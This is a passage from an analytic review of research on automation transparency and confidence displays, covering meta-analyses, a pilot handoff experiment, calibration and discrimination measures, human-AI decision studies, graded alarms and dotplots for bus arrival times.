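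The better instructions may not be the only reason for this. The later students also used a different aid, which took the give-way rules into account as the earlier one had not. They may have followed its advice more often because it agreed with rules they had just learned.

### Why three reviews of the evidence disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and described the pattern of results without calculating an average. Sargent, Walters and Wickens estimated the size of the effects in a 2023 meta-analysis, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise. Rajabiyazdi also used meta-analysis, in a 2023 University of Toronto thesis, but reached a more cautious conclusion.

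| Synthesis | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Description of 17 experiments in safety-critical fields | A promising trend for awareness and performance, without added workload for people who supervise a system or answer its proposals |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens | Meta-analysis | A large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, with better awareness and more dependence on the automation |
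| Rajabiyazdi | Meta-analysis of ten studies | The data do not establish that transparency improves task performance on average |

Rajabiyazdi's conclusion is more compatible with the others than it seems. Even if the benefit is real, a meta-analysis can estimate a positive effect without being able to rule out zero, especially when it includes few studies and their results vary a lot. As an invented example, suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations on average, but that the effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.8. With ten studies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, even if every study measured its own effect perfectly. With 30 studies, it would run from about 0.1 to 0.7, which excludes zero.

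The syntheses also cover different things. Sargent and colleagues counted several kinds of information as transparency, including the raw data behind a recommendation, the system's confidence and instructions about its algorithm. We can learn little about any one of these displays from an average over all of them.

The increase in dependence could itself improve accuracy. When a system is usually right and does better than an unaided person, accepting more of its advice tends to improve people's results, whether or not they understand the system better. Tatasciore's students improved in this way. Sargent and colleagues looked at automation failures as well as normal operation, but a large average improvement in accuracy does not prove that people catch more of the system's errors.

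The underlying experiments also have weaknesses. Only nine of the 17 in the 2022 review measured situation awareness, and some relied on people's ratings of their own awareness. One study found an improvement with SAGAT but none with SART, which measures only how aware people feel. In 12 of the experiments, the participants were not experts in the task, and most were students or local residents. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

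### An experiment with Army aviators

A recent US Army experiment seems to contradict the favourable reviews, though its published averages support only part of what the researchers conclude. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) conclude that a transparent display raised pilots' workload and that pilots understood more and predicted better without it. They recommend leaving the transparency information off the display during demanding flight and showing it mainly in training or on request.

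The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, they had four simultaneous tasks: responding to lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. An automated system could take over any of them. It was about as good as a novice, with a target score of 80% on three tasks and 85% on the circle task.

The system estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress, and used upper and lower thresholds to decide when to take over a task or give one back. The experiment varied two things:

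- The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let pilots adjust to some extent how the system made its decisions. The opaque display had only a switch for each task.
- With voluntary handoffs, the system suggested a change by changing the colour of a switch, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system switched tasks by itself, and the pilot could neither refuse nor take a task back.

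Each pilot flew one ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, in varying order. During each session, the researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, scored from 0 to 1. After each session, pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored out of 100.

| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
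| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 61.1 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 61.8 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 62.2 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was better with the opaque display, as the report's summary states, though the difference was only 0.03 with voluntary handoffs. Projection was much better with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 against 0.29, but the summary states the opposite. Mislabelled columns can't explain the contradiction, because swapping the two displays would make the projection scores agree with the summary but the comprehension scores disagree with it.

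The evidence for higher workload has a similar problem. Pilots' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, either after the sessions or when the system asked for them every 30 seconds. The claim of higher workload comes from a combined analysis of ten measures. Only two of these differed significantly when tested separately: how efficiently pilots handled several tasks at once and how well they responded to the lights. The researchers had reversed the sign of both scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Given that reversal, the averages show that pilots did better on both with the transparent display. The combined score may run backwards, with higher values meaning less workload. This can easily happen with this type of analysis because the direction of its components is arbitrary. Until someone checks the original data, the experiment is poor evidence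 that transparency raises workload.

Some of the questions were also a weak test of awareness. For example, the researchers measured projection by asking how many seconds remained until the next workload question. A pilot could answer that well without knowing what the aircraft or the automation would do next.

### Voluntary and forced handoffs

The experiment gives clearer support for letting pilots decide on handoffs. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and radio task scores averaged 69 and 44. However, pilots scored slightly lower on perception questions with voluntary handoffs (0.56) than with forced ones (0.64).

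Part of the gain in comprehension probably comes from memory. One of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember a switch they pressed themselves better than one that changed without them. Remembering this is still useful, because pilots need to know which tasks are theirs.

Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handoffs improved trust calibration, by which they mean that pilots spent less time looking at tasks the system was handling. The difference was significant by itself only on the fuel task, where this share of viewing time averaged 13% with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. Pilots' ratings of their trust did not differ significantly.

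Looking less at an automated task does not show that a pilot trusts it the right amount. The automation was equally reliable in every condition, so the experiment could not test whether trust changed with reliability. A system that scores about 80% also needs some checking. With voluntary handoffs, the pilots may have had better-founded trust or may just have checked less.

The forced handoffs in this experiment were also unusually strict. Many real systems take control by themselves but let the operator take it back, an option the experiment did not include. Voluntary handoffs have drawbacks too. Each suggestion gives a busy operator another decision to make, and voluntary handoffs are useless if the operator is unconscious or hasn't noticed the danger. Vogl and colleagues accept forced handoffs in emergencies, such as to avoid a collision, but want the system to give a clear reason and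 let the crew resume control quickly.

The study had 24 participants and ten-minute sessions, so it can't show how pilots would behave after months with such a system. Each pilot tried every combination, which gives more precise comparisons than four separate groups of six would. But the desktop task had no motion and little at stake, and Vogl and colleagues call for tests in better simulators and real aircraft.

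### Which displays help, and for which tasks

Even allowing for these doubts about the Army study, the evidence is uneven. One possible explanation is where the information appears. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson describe three experiments in a full nuclear power plant simulator, and the 2022 review reports the results.

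In the first two experiments, licensed operators used an interface that showed the automation's activity beside the pumps, valves and other components it controlled. It also had some dedicated displays and messages. Operators reported less workload, responded faster and detected more problems than with a traditional interface. They rated their own awareness higher only in the second experiment, where messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In the third, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current and past activities. Awareness and workload did not change, and operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant than those without them.

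A separate panel may distract operators from the process they are supposed to watch, but the experiments can't establish this because the automation changed along with the displays. An agent that runs a whole plant is harder to follow than one that controls a few components, which could also explain the results. A fair test would keep the automation and the information the same and vary only where the information appears.

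Available time is only part of the explanation. Navigators took longer when they saw the system's reasoning, whereas Tatasciore's students made correct decisions faster. In an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency made participants more accurate without slowing them down while they also did a second task. The difference probably depends on whether the display saves work. The students had to compare the vehicles on three criteria anyway, and the graph spared them much of the arithmetic. The navigators had more to read before they could say what the ship was going to do.

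The operator's task also makes a difference. The 2022 review sorted its experiments into three groups:

| Task | Experiments | Results with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions and no change in workload; too little data on awareness |
| Supervise and intervene when necessary | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
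| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern |

An operator who has to answer a system's proposal can use its reasons immediately, but one who only monitors the system may have no immediate use for them. Missing data also helps explain why the six monitoring experiments show no pattern, since only one of them measured performance. Researchers can't count good interventions when participants have no way to intervene. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the people who need the most help, such as drivers and pilots, who monitor for long periods and then have to act suddenly.

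Finally, displays that researchers call transparent can show very different things. In one experiment, people supervised a robot that announced that there was an obstacle on one side and that it was turning to the other. Adding that it turned "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve their awareness, presumably because they could work that out themselves. The Army panel showed the system's estimate of the pilot's workload. This could help a pilot predict when the system would take over a task, but it would not help the pilot notice that the system had set the radio to the wrong frequency. Results for that panel are therefore weak evidence about a display that explains why a drone should take the coastal route.

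Since the same information can help at one moment and get in the way at another, some researchers want the display to adapt. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes this for people who supervise autonomous ships from shore. Software would estimate the operator's state and choose among an overview, the reasons for a manoeuvre, its uncertainty, the alternatives and instructions for an emergency takeover. There is no evidence yet that this design works. A display that changes by itself also adds modes, and an operator may not know whether a warning is absent because all is well or because the software hid it.

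Showing reasons only on request avoids that problem and keeps the screen clear, but operators have to suspect an error before they'll ask. The Tempe operator would have had no reason to ask why the car wasn't braking. To help people catch errors they don't suspect, the display has to show the plan automatically, in a form they can compare at a glance with the road, the map or the traffic.

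## Do people decide better when a system shows how confident it is?

A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely each output is to be right, such as "80%" beside a diagnosis. An operator can read it faster than a list of reasons, and it can alert them to a doubtful output they would not have questioned. But it can improve decisions only if outputs with higher estimates are right more often and the operator does better than the system on the cases where its confidence is low.

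### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. When a well-calibrated weather model gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Many machine learning models are overconfident. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain for a set of days, only 70% of which are rainy.

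A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's outputs into groups by confidence, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. In each group, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *n*) × |*accₘ* − *confₘ*|

Here *n* is the total number of outputs and *nₘ* is the number in group *m*. *accₘ* is the share of outputs in that group that are right, and *confₘ* is the group's average confidence. Σ means adding up the results for all groups. A perfectly calibrated system has an error of 0.

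Calibration alone doesn't help an operator find the mistakes. A system that is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every output is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell which outputs to doubt. The system also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. One measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

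Suppose a system handles 100 cases and gets 80 right. It is right in 57 of 60 cases of one kind and 23 of 40 cases of another. The table compares three ways it could display its confidence.

| Confidence on the 60 cases | Confidence on the 40 cases | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.5% | 0 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.114 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, confidence is 4 points too high on 60% of the cases and 22.5 points too high on the rest, so the error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.114. A designer can fix this by replacing "99%" with "95%" and "80%" with "57.5%". No such replacement can improve the third row, because the system gives every case the same number. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the same point, using the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination. Designers can often correct calibration after training, but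 improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training.

### When it pays to overrule a doubtful answer

An operator who always follows this system gets 80 of the 100 cases right. If the operator follows it only on the 60 high-confidence cases and decides the other 40 alone, the result depends on how good the operator is at those 40.

| Who decides the 40 low-confidence cases | Their accuracy on the 60 | Their accuracy on the 40 | Final answers right (of 100) |
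|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 95% | 57.5% | 57 + 23 = 80 |
| Operator A | 70% | 70% | 57 + 28 = 85 |
| Operator B | 80% | 55% | 57 + 22 = 79 |

Operators A and B would each be right 70% of the time working alone. Operator A gains five cases by using the confidence display, but operator B loses one because B has trouble with the same cases as the system. B would do better to ignore the display and always follow the system.

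The final accuracy is *F* + *h* × *L*, where *F* is the share of all cases in which the operator follows the system and it is right, *L* is the share that the operator decides alone, and *h* is the operator's accuracy on those. For operator A this is 0.57 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.85. Showing confidence helps only if *h* is higher than the system's own accuracy on the same cases, which is 57.5% here. An operator who meets this condition has complementary skill. As the example of the two operators shows, we can't tell from overall accuracy whether an operator has it.

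### Pilots who had to deal with ice

Pilots benefited from a confidence display in an experiment on in-flight icing. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle the ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so acting on a wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

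Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, this display showed both the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

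A likely reason is that the pilots had more to go on than the confidence score. They could see how the aircraft reacted to their first response and had the skill to try another. Low confidence gave them a reason to watch for signs of failure instead of assuming the aid was right. In many office tasks, the operator enters a decision and then sees nothing that would reveal a mistake.

### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

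*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which showing people an AI's confidence affected when they relied on it but did not make their decisions more accurate. The 72 participants, recruited online, predicted whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and how common high incomes were among people with each attribute. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one.

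After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that this confidence was well calibrated. They chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants would see plenty of uncertain predictions.

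Participants who did not see the AI's confidence chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the confidence chose the AI's prediction much more often when it was above 80%, even in a version of the task where they had to decide whether to use the prediction without seeing it. By this behavioural measure, showing the confidence made trust better calibrated.

But final accuracy did not differ significantly. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants did worse than the AI at every level of its confidence, although the gap was smaller when its confidence was low. Like operator B, they had no better answers to give when the AI was unsure. When it was sure, they usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

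Half of the participants worked with an AI that they knew had no data on people's marital status, the most important attribute. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other participants. This is not very surprising, because the AI was almost as accurate on test data without this attribute (83%) as with it (84%), and information the system lacks helps people only if they can use it to correct the system's mistakes.

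Each combination of conditions had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Still, the pattern is mathematically expected when people and the system find the same cases difficult.

### What happens when confidence separates right from wrong

Li and Steyvers tested whether better discrimination improves decisions. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer before learning the right one. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination. The fifth was right 55% of the time but had excellent discrimination.

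Li and Steyvers also calculated how well an ideal operator would do if they knew how accurate the AI was at each level of confidence and followed it whenever it was more likely than they were to be right. The ideal results below come from entering 55%, the average unaided accuracy of all participants, into Li and Steyvers's formula.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Ideal final accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
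|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Participants did better when discrimination was higher, and they came within about four points of the ideal. With the 55% AI, they did as well as with the best of the 66% AIs and significantly better than with the other three. An organisation that buys the most accurate system may therefore get worse decisions than with a less accurate one whose mistakes are easier to spot. In the last row, participants slightly exceeded the ideal. This is possible because that group was a little better than average without help, at 57%. The formula also assumes that people are equally sure of every answer, but real people can also use their own doubts.

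Like those in Zhang's experiment, these participants were less accurate than the AI overall, but these participants still benefited, probably because of where the AI made its mistakes. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so the AI's mistakes presumably did not fall on animations that were harder for people. When an AI with an AUC of 0.99 showed low confidence, it was usually wrong, so a participant who was right about half the time was much more likely to be correct. In real work, a blurred scan or a badly worded question is often difficult for both the person and the system, so improvements of this size are less likely.

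Under the formula, an operator who is only guessing, as a novice might be, does best to follow the system every time, and better discrimination does not improve their decisions.

### Can people correct miscalibrated confidence?

Better calibration seems to affect decisions less than better discrimination does. Nizri and colleagues tested the effect of calibration with 150 people who read rain forecasts and 175 who acted as loan officers. The first group said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. The second rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the model's prediction. Recalibration cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Participants' trust ratings did not change significantly, and their decisions followed the predictions about as closely as before.

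The original errors were small, so many people may have had no reason to act differently. Someone who would cancel a picnic at a 70% chance of rain would also cancel it at 78%. Calibration matters more when an operator compares the risk with the cost of checking. If a mistake costs 30 times as much as a check that would reliably catch it, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 3%. A system that displays 99% confidence when it is right 95% of the time would lead the operator to skip worthwhile checks.

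Nizri and colleagues also tried making the numbers more extreme, because people tend to treat a very high probability as lower than it is. If people respond to "90%" as though it were 80%, the system would display "90%" when the true figure is 80%. Decisions then followed the calibrated model's predictions significantly more closely in both tasks. But people who follow a prediction more closely don't necessarily decide better, and the displayed numbers are no longer accurate. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence made people's final answers more accurate. Exaggeration can help when people follow good advice too little, but it makes overreliance worse when the advice is bad.

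It could also stop working if people learn what the numbers really mean. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 participants, who judged whether an AI's answers about coloured dots were right. All colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and after each of 50 trials participants were told whether their judgement was correct. The AI's confidence followed one of four patterns.

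| Pattern of confidence | Best rule for judging the AI right | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, because they had learned to treat a middling confidence score as a bad sign. Participants found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups. People start with the reasonable belief that higher confidence means a better answer, and many participants kept that belief throughout the study.

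This is good evidence that people can correct a consistent bias within minutes, but the conditions were very favourable. Participants received feedback immediately after every trial, and the bias never changed. In practice, a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, and a software update can change how often an AI is right when it reports 80% confidence. The AI's confidence in the experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants gave no answers of their own, so the experiment can't show whether they would have decided better with the AI than without it.

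### Why people may not use the number

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles and told them the AI was about 76% accurate. The students got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, which seems to show that they wasted good advice. An explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%.

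The gap between 49.8% and 76% is not a fair measure of how much good advice the students ignored. The 76% was a rough average for two different models, measured on other sets of puzzles. Percentages published in a further analysis imply that the AI was right in only about 52% of 206 trials in which students had first disagreed with it. Always following the AI on those trials would have worked about as well as what the students did. The experiment also showed no confidence for individual answers, so it tests a general claim about accuracy, not a confidence display.

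Two larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of displaying probabilities. In each, the AI was right on six of ten questions, and each version of the display had 20 participants. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they found the right answer when it was wrong.

| Task and display | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
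|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, participants without AI help got 24.6% right. Those who saw probabilities did much better, but not significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answer. On the logic questions, probabilities made no useful difference, while explanations of the answer choices clearly helped. The probabilities added little partly because nobody had calibrated them, and on the logic questions the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

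But people also failed to make full use of the probabilities they had. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate participants would have been on the visual puzzles if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than ten percentage points above that of the next most likely answer, and otherwise kept their own. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from no longer rejecting the AI's right answers, while corrections of its wrong answers fell slightly. The rule is promising, but the calculation reused 20 people's responses to ten puzzles, and nobody in the study used the rule while solving them.

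A confidence display may also make people more sure of themselves without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Also seeing an explanation made no difference to their confidence.

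Experts under competitive pressure paid little attention to confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in teams with 16 AI agents and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt the agents' answers. For these decisions, the human players agreed on a first answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then settled on a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Even someone who always knew which of the two agents to pick would have been right 77.6% of the time.

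Confidence probably contributed little to this success, because it did not strongly predict whether a team switched to an agent's answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. Players cited agreement between the two agents in 54.8% of revisions and their own knowledge in 35.0%, but confidence in only 2.2%. When they relied on confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time, though this figure is rough because they rarely did so.

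The players had good reason to be sceptical. Different people had built the agents, so 90% confidence from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one game, an agent gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while the other gave the right one with 87%. When people and agents disagreed, picking the more confident answer worked barely better than chance. Agreement between agents was a better guide but could also mislead. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams whose first answer was right abandoned it more than 10% of the time.

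The success of these teams fits the idea that people and AI have complementary skills. The question writers deliberately included some material that was hard for AI but easier for people, and some that was hard for people but easier for AI. But the study was observational, and the agents' confidence, explanations and accuracy varied together, so it can't show what players would have done with well-calibrated confidence scores.

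### When confidence is worth displaying

An organisation can find out in advance whether its operators have the skill to benefit from a confidence display. It can take past cases with known outcomes, have operators decide them without help, and compare their accuracy with the system's at each level of confidence. If the operators are less accurate than the system even where its confidence is lowest, a display will not improve their decisions unless they respond to low confidence with something other than their own guess, such as ordering another test or passing the case to a specialist.

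Such a check takes time. In the 100-case example, operator A has to decide 40 cases personally to gain five right answers, or eight cases for each. If every case takes ten minutes, that is 80 minutes per extra right answer, which is reasonable for cancer diagnoses but not for sorting customer emails. If A can instead look up the answer in a reliable source and gets 38 of the 40 right, the same 40 checks gain 15 right answers, or fewer than three checks for each. A faster or more reliable way to check can therefore help more than a more precise confidence score.

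Operators also need to find out how their decisions turned out, or they can't learn how far to trust the system's confidence. When outcomes arrive late, practice on past cases could provide some of this feedback, but operators would need to repeat it after each update that changes the scores. Operators can compare confidence between systems only if all of them use the same scale, which the quiz agents did not. Showing the estimate as a number, word, colour or picture can make it easier or harder to understand, but it can't give operators a skill they lack.

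Reading a score beside every output also takes attention. The slides from NDIA describe a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada that tested cues meant to prompt people to reconsider their trust. Every kind of cue they tried improved trust calibration compared with no cue. The slides recommend giving such cues only when someone's trust clearly needs correcting. This would take less attention, but the software would have to judge correctly when someone trusts it too much or too little.

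When a score does make operators stop, they need something they can check quickly. In a quiz game, one agent supported the players' answer with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80%. After reading both explanations, the players switched to the less confident agent's answer, which was right. They chose it because the agent had cited the text of the question, which they had in front of them.

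## Should confidence be shown as a number, a word, a colour or a picture?

A designer can show the same estimate as "80%", as the word "likely", as an amber light or as 20 dots with 16 filled. The format affects how fast operators can read the estimate and what they can do with it.

| Format | What the operator can do with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Compare outputs, or weigh the risk of an error against the cost of checking | It looks more exact than it is |
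| Word | Understand it quickly and repeat it to a colleague | Two people take it to mean different probabilities |
| Colour | React almost without reading | It hides the threshold between bands and the differences within a band |
| Picture of possible outcomes | Choose how much risk to take | It needs space and, for most people, an explanation |

### Numbers and words

Numbers are the easiest format to calculate with. An operator who knows how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check would take can work out whether a confidence of 93% is low enough to justify a check, but can't do this with "very likely" or a green light.

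A number can look more precise than it is. Suppose a system was right in 40 of the 50 past cases that most resemble the current one. The best estimate is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be between about 69% and 91%. Displaying "80.3%" hides that uncertainty. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research on bathroom scales in which people took a single reading to be more precise than it was. Rounding to "about 80%" or "8 out of 10" avoids most of the problem.

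Words avoid false precision, but people disagree about what they mean. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official definitions also differ. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55–80%. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* that the meaning can also change with the context. Printing the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", at least shows readers which definition applies.

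In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues chose words over percentages because, they argue, people interpret percentages inconsistently. They note that 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and as medium in another. But this example is at least as good an argument against words. Users who see "high" in one system and "medium" in the other can't tell that the confidence is the same, as they could if both systems showed "75%".

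Their experiment shows how strongly such words can influence people. For each of 20 logic puzzles, 184 participants gave a first answer and then received advice, labelled with a confidence level, from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The label fitted the advice in eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading in seven, showing the reverse, and showed medium confidence in the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a fitting label and by 2 points after advice with a misleading one. Every participant saw the same advice and label on a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

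### Splitting one alarm into two

An alarm is the crudest confidence display, because it reduces an estimate to "yes" or "no". If a hazard is present in 1% of cases, an alarm that detects 95% of hazards but also goes off in 5% of harmless cases will be right in only 16% of its alerts. In 20,000 cases, 200 of them hazards, it would produce 190 true alerts and 990 false ones.

The system usually has stronger evidence for some alerts than for others. A designer can add a second, higher threshold and colour the alerts above it red and the others amber. The red alerts include 70% of the hazards and 0.5% of the harmless cases.

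| Signal | Hazards | Harmless cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 190 | 990 | 16% |
| Red | 140 | 99 | 59% |
| Amber | 50 | 891 | 5% |

More than half of the red alerts are real hazards, compared with about one in 19 of the amber alerts, so an operator short of time can check the red ones first. Ignoring the amber alerts would be dangerous, because they include a quarter of all the hazards. The detector itself has not improved and still misses 10 hazards.

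The colours don't show any of these percentages. Depending on where the designer set the upper threshold, red might be right 90% of the time or 30%, and the light would look the same. Two cases just above and below the threshold get different colours although their risks are almost equal, while a case just above it gets the same colour as a near-certain hazard. Operators need to know how often each colour is right and to be told when the threshold changes. A word or symbol beside each colour helps people who can't distinguish red from green.

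### Experiments with graded alarms

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms, which show how likely a signal is, with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal. They concluded that these alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. The evidence was thin, since only four people took part, and the benefit appeared only when the workload was high.

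In a later experiment in Berlin, 60 participants handled orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers for a fault. Half saw every alert as a red alarm, and the other half saw the same number of alerts divided into red alarms and amber warnings. In the graded system, red alarms were right 14 times out of 16. Within each half, some participants could open a picture of the container to check an alert, and others had to decide without it.

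Without the picture, people acted on about two-thirds of the single alarms. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. At these rates, people in the example above would catch about 154 hazards instead of 127, and respond needlessly about 374 times instead of 663. The real gain would probably be smaller, because red alarms in the example are right only 59% of the time and people would trust them less.

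With the picture, both groups made equally few wrong decisions. People with the single alarm checked 92% of the alerts. Those with the graded system checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the rest of the red alarms without checking. In both conditions, people with the graded system completed more orders correctly. When people can check alerts, the main benefit of a graded alarm may be the time it saves for other work.

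Other studies found less benefit. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) reported no benefit for a second task in an air traffic experiment, although their alarm graded the distance between aircraft, which isn't quite the same as likelihood. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) found that a graded alarm with a low first threshold did no better than a single alarm that tended to miss hazards. These studies used different tasks and thresholds, so they are not strict failures to replicate, but they show that adding an amber band doesn't guarantee an improvement. The Berlin experiment was also unlike most safety work, since 68 of every 100 containers set off an alert and operators could settle every doubt by checking the picture. An operator who sees one alert a week has far fewer chances to learn what amber means.

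### Dots for bus arrivals

A passenger deciding when to leave for the bus needs to know how likely it is to come at each minute, which a single probability can't show. Designers usually draw this as a density plot, a smooth curve that is highest over the most likely times, but people find it hard to judge the areas under it.

Kay and colleagues developed the quantile dotplot to let them count instead. It divides the probability into equal parts and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, each one stands for a 5% chance. In this invented example, a bus may come between 6 and 12 minutes from now:

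| Minutes from now | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A passenger who reaches the stop at minute 8 has a 15% chance (three dots) of missing the bus, because it may have come at minute 6 or 7. That may be fine for a lunch with friends. On the way to an exam, the same passenger might accept only a 5% chance (one dot) and arrive at minute 7. A line of text such as "85% chance of arriving in 8 minutes or later" gives the risk for minute 8 but not for minute 7.

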